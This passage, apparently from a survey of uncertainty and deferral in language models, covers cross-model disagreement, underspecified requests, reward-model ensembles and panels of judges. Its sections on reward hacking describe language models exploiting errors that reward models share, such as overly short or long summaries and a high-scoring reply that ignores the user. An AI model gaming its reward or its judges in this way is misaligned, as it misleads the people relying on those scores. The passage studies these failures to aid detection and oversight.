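When one model repeats an error, another may not make it. Hamidieh and colleagues use five models from different companies, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, as the hypotheses, so they don't have to train an ensemble. One could also train several small adapters on a single base model, but Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' results suggest that this greatly reduces the disagreement.

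The method compares answers by similarity of meaning. In the simplest version, similarity is 1 for the same meaning and 0 otherwise, and there are three scores:

- **Self-disagreement** is the chance that two answers from the model in question differ.
- **Total disagreement** is the chance that one of its answers differs from the answer of a model drawn at random from the group.
- **Excess disagreement** is the total minus the self-disagreement.

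Suppose one of five models always gives the same wrong answer, and only one of the other four agrees with it. Its self-disagreement is 0, but its total and excess disagreement are both 0.6 if the group includes the model itself. A trigger based on total disagreement can therefore catch an error that repeatedly sampling that model misses.

The excess is similar to the one that gave the variance score earlier, but it can be negative because one model stays fixed. If that model gives the right answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, its self-disagreement is 0.48. If every other model is always right, it disagrees with them only 40% of the time, so the excess is −0.08.

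Hamidieh and colleagues compared the three scores on ten tasks, sampling ten answers per question in total. Among the answers with the lowest self-disagreement, the wrong ones had clearly higher excess disagreement than the right ones. The next table shows accuracy, averaged over the five models, when the model abstained on the 20% of questions with the highest score.

| Task | Self-disagreement | Excess disagreement | Total disagreement |
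|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 66.2% | 67.2% | 69.2% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 69.0% | 61.8% | 70.2% |
| NQ-open (search queries) | 57.2% | 52.8% | 57.5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 54.8% | 54.0% | 54.2% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 75.0% | 75.0% | 73.0% |

Total disagreement helped most on HotpotQA, and by about a point or less on the other general questions. Its average risk over all levels of coverage was the lowest on all ten tasks. Excess disagreement alone was worse than self-disagreement on seven of them. These results match the experiments with image classifiers, where total uncertainty usually beat disagreement when the test counted all errors.

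Comparing models does not solve the problem of several right answers. The excess was least useful for summaries, where two good ones can differ in content. It worked best on tasks such as translation, where the models gave similar answers when they were right and different ones when they were wrong. Hamidieh and colleagues also warn that models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes. On the short factual questions in SimpleQA, comparison with other models raised error detection from 59% to 70% for GPT-4o (2024), but only from 53% to 58% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025).

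### When the user has the missing information

Kirchhof and colleagues argue that the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty fits language-model agents poorly, because an agent can ask questions. Suppose a user asks when a film came out without naming a country. Knowing more about films would not settle which date the user wants, so the uncertainty seems aleatoric. But one follow-up question would remove it, which makes it seem epistemic. They borrow an argument from engineering to suggest that the uncertainty counts as epistemic until the agent decides to stop asking, and as aleatoric afterwards.

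They call this kind of uncertainty underspecification. It can also concern the task, for example when a user pastes in a text without explaining whether to summarize or correct it. If t is a possible task and x the conversation so far, the model's distribution over replies y is

P(y|x) = Σ P(y|t) P(t|x), summed over the tasks t

This has the form of a predictive mixture, with the tasks as hypotheses and P(t|x) as their weights. Mutual information between the task and the reply would measure how much the reply depends on what the user wants. More training data would not reduce it, because only the user knows which task they meant. Such cases are common; Kirchhof and colleagues cite a finding that 56% of the test questions in a dataset of Google searches were ambiguous.

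This matters for deferral mainly because it affects who should receive the case. A film expert who reads the same question has the same problem as the model, while the user can solve it in a word. A score that does not distinguish a missing fact from an unclear intention cannot be used to choose between the expert and the user. *ReDAct* (2026), for example, has a small model propose each step of a task and a larger model take over when a score based on the small model's word probabilities exceeds a threshold. This can save money when the small model lacks ability, but it may not help when the instructions are unclear, because the larger model receives the same ones.

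Kirchhof and colleagues accept that the two terms remain useful in training, especially for choosing which examples to label. They also accept that a number is better than a verbal explanation when another program has to act on it, such as by abstaining when a score crosses a threshold. Their argument therefore still allows a score to be used as a trigger, though it counts against reading the score as a fixed property of a question. It also suggests that an agent should score each question it could ask by how much the answer would improve its reply.

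### Reward models as candidate objectives

Developers often train language models on human preferences. They first train a reward model, a network that gives each response a numerical score, on pairs of responses that people have compared. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. The language model can learn to exploit errors in the scores, which researchers call reward hacking. If several reward models fit the human comparisons about equally well, each is a hypothesis about what people want.

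The variance of reward models' raw scores can be misleading. In the usual model of preferences, the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between the two scores. If one reward model gives two responses 1 and 3, and another gives them 11 and 13, both predict an 88% chance that people prefer the second response, yet the variance of each response's score is 25. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by predicting the difference directly. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) instead adds a training term that keeps the scores near zero.

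Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and size, using five pretraining runs on general text and five separate fine-tuning runs from each. The models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary comparisons. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half of the time on two of the tasks. The reward models also disagreed more as a language model was trained to score highly on one of them. A disagreement score ought to be useful here, because the reward models disagree where the training data no longer constrain them.

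### Lowering the reward when reward models disagree

One way to handle disagreement among reward models is to subtract the standard deviation of their scores from the average. If five reward models all give a response a score of 2, its reward stays at 2. If they give it 4, 4, 4, 1 and −3, the average is still 2 but the standard deviation is 2.8, so the reward falls to −0.8. The language model learns to avoid responses that the reward models disagree about, including any that people would have liked, and no case is deferred to a person.

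Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles were more robust than single reward models, especially when the members came from different pretraining runs. But the ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, because their members shared some errors. Models trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, models trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic answers. In one example, all the reward models gave a good score to a long reply that did not answer the user.

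*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lowers the reward when either the reward models in its ensemble or the human annotators disagree among themselves. It reports 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking in simple grid worlds, but these offer far fewer ways to mislead every reward model at once than written language does. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) estimates uncertainty with a single reward model, on the grounds that running an ensemble throughout the training of a large language model takes too much computation.

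### Errors that all the judges share

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show exactly which errors disagreement misses. Suppose each of J judges makes an error c + u, where c is common to all of them and u is independent for each. Then

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement between the scores = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

The common error appears only in the first line. For a panel of four judges with Var(c) = 1 and Var(u) = 0.2, the error variance is 1.05 and the disagreement is 0.15. For a second panel of four with Var(c) = 0 and Var(u) = 4, the error variance is 1 and the disagreement is 3. Disagreement is 20 times as large in the second panel, although its average is slightly more accurate.

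No formula can detect an error that all the judges share by using their scores alone. If every judge overrates a response by 1, the scores are the same as if the response were better by 1 and the judges were right. Detecting the error requires outside evidence, such as a person's verdict or the result of a program that checks the answer.

Searching for high scores makes the shared error worse. Under Afrin and Shihab's assumptions, if a program picks the highest-scoring of K responses, the expected overestimate is at most √(2 ln K) standard deviations of the average score's error, apart from any constant offset. This limit is 1.2 standard deviations for two responses and 2.6 for 32. In one of their tests, a panel of four real reward models was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent judges.

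In another test, five reward models chose among 32 attempts by a very weak model at each of 120 school mathematics problems. Their average score picked a correct solution for 10.0% of the problems, and the average with a penalty for disagreement picked one for 10.8%, a difference well within chance. Averaging did better than using single reward models, but there was no clear evidence that penalizing disagreement helped further.

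Afrin and Shihab also cite Gleave and Irving (2022), who found that using an ensemble's disagreement to choose which comparisons people should label did no better than choosing at random, and that the disagreement was only weakly related to error. Eisenstein and colleagues note that this may be because all the ensemble's members started from the same pretrained model.

### Passing a comparison to a stronger judge

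Xu and colleagues' reward model compares two responses and defers to DeepSeek-R1, a slower reasoning model, when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The hypotheses are possible weights for the network's last layer. The score increases with the variance of the predicted difference between the responses across these weights, which is larger for pairs unlike the training data. Xu and colleagues leave out uncertainty from divided human preferences, because a stronger judge cannot settle a question on which people differ.

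They tested this on two collections of comparisons with known answers and also passed the same number of pairs to the judge at random.

| Share of pairs passed on | RewardBench: uncertain pairs | RewardBench: random pairs | RM-Bench: uncertain pairs | RM-Bench: random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 87.3% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 9–11% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 24–27% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
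| 42–44% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All | 92.3% | 92.3% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, sending 42.5% of the pairs to the judge gave 86% of the improvement from sending all of them. For ordinary chat, the combination was 98.3% accurate, compared with 95.8% for the reward model alone and 95.5% for the judge alone. The judge also took longer on the uncertain pairs, so the number of calls understates the time it needed.

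When Xu and colleagues trained a language model with this system, the gains were smaller. Its win rate on a set of difficult prompts was 28.1% without the judge, 29.8% when the judge decided the most uncertain 18% of pairs, and 28.5% when it decided a similar number of randomly chosen pairs. The only comparison was with random choice, so the results do not show whether total uncertainty would have worked better as the trigger. Xu and colleagues suggest sending the most uncertain pairs to people but did not test this.

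A panel of judges may also be more useful for deferral than for voting. *OSReward* (2026) tested models that judge whether a program has completed a task on a computer. Adding judges to a vote did not help, although at least one judge in the pool was right in 99% of cases. Deferral can make use of such a pool because it only requires detecting that the judges disagree, not identifying which one is right. If a person decided every split case, only unanimous errors would escape review, and these make up at most 1% of all cases. The person's workload could still be large, since even a single judge changed 6–9% of its verdicts when rerun on the same input. The 1% figure also comes from programs that were not trained to satisfy these judges. Such training favours errors that all the judges share, so it could raise the figure.
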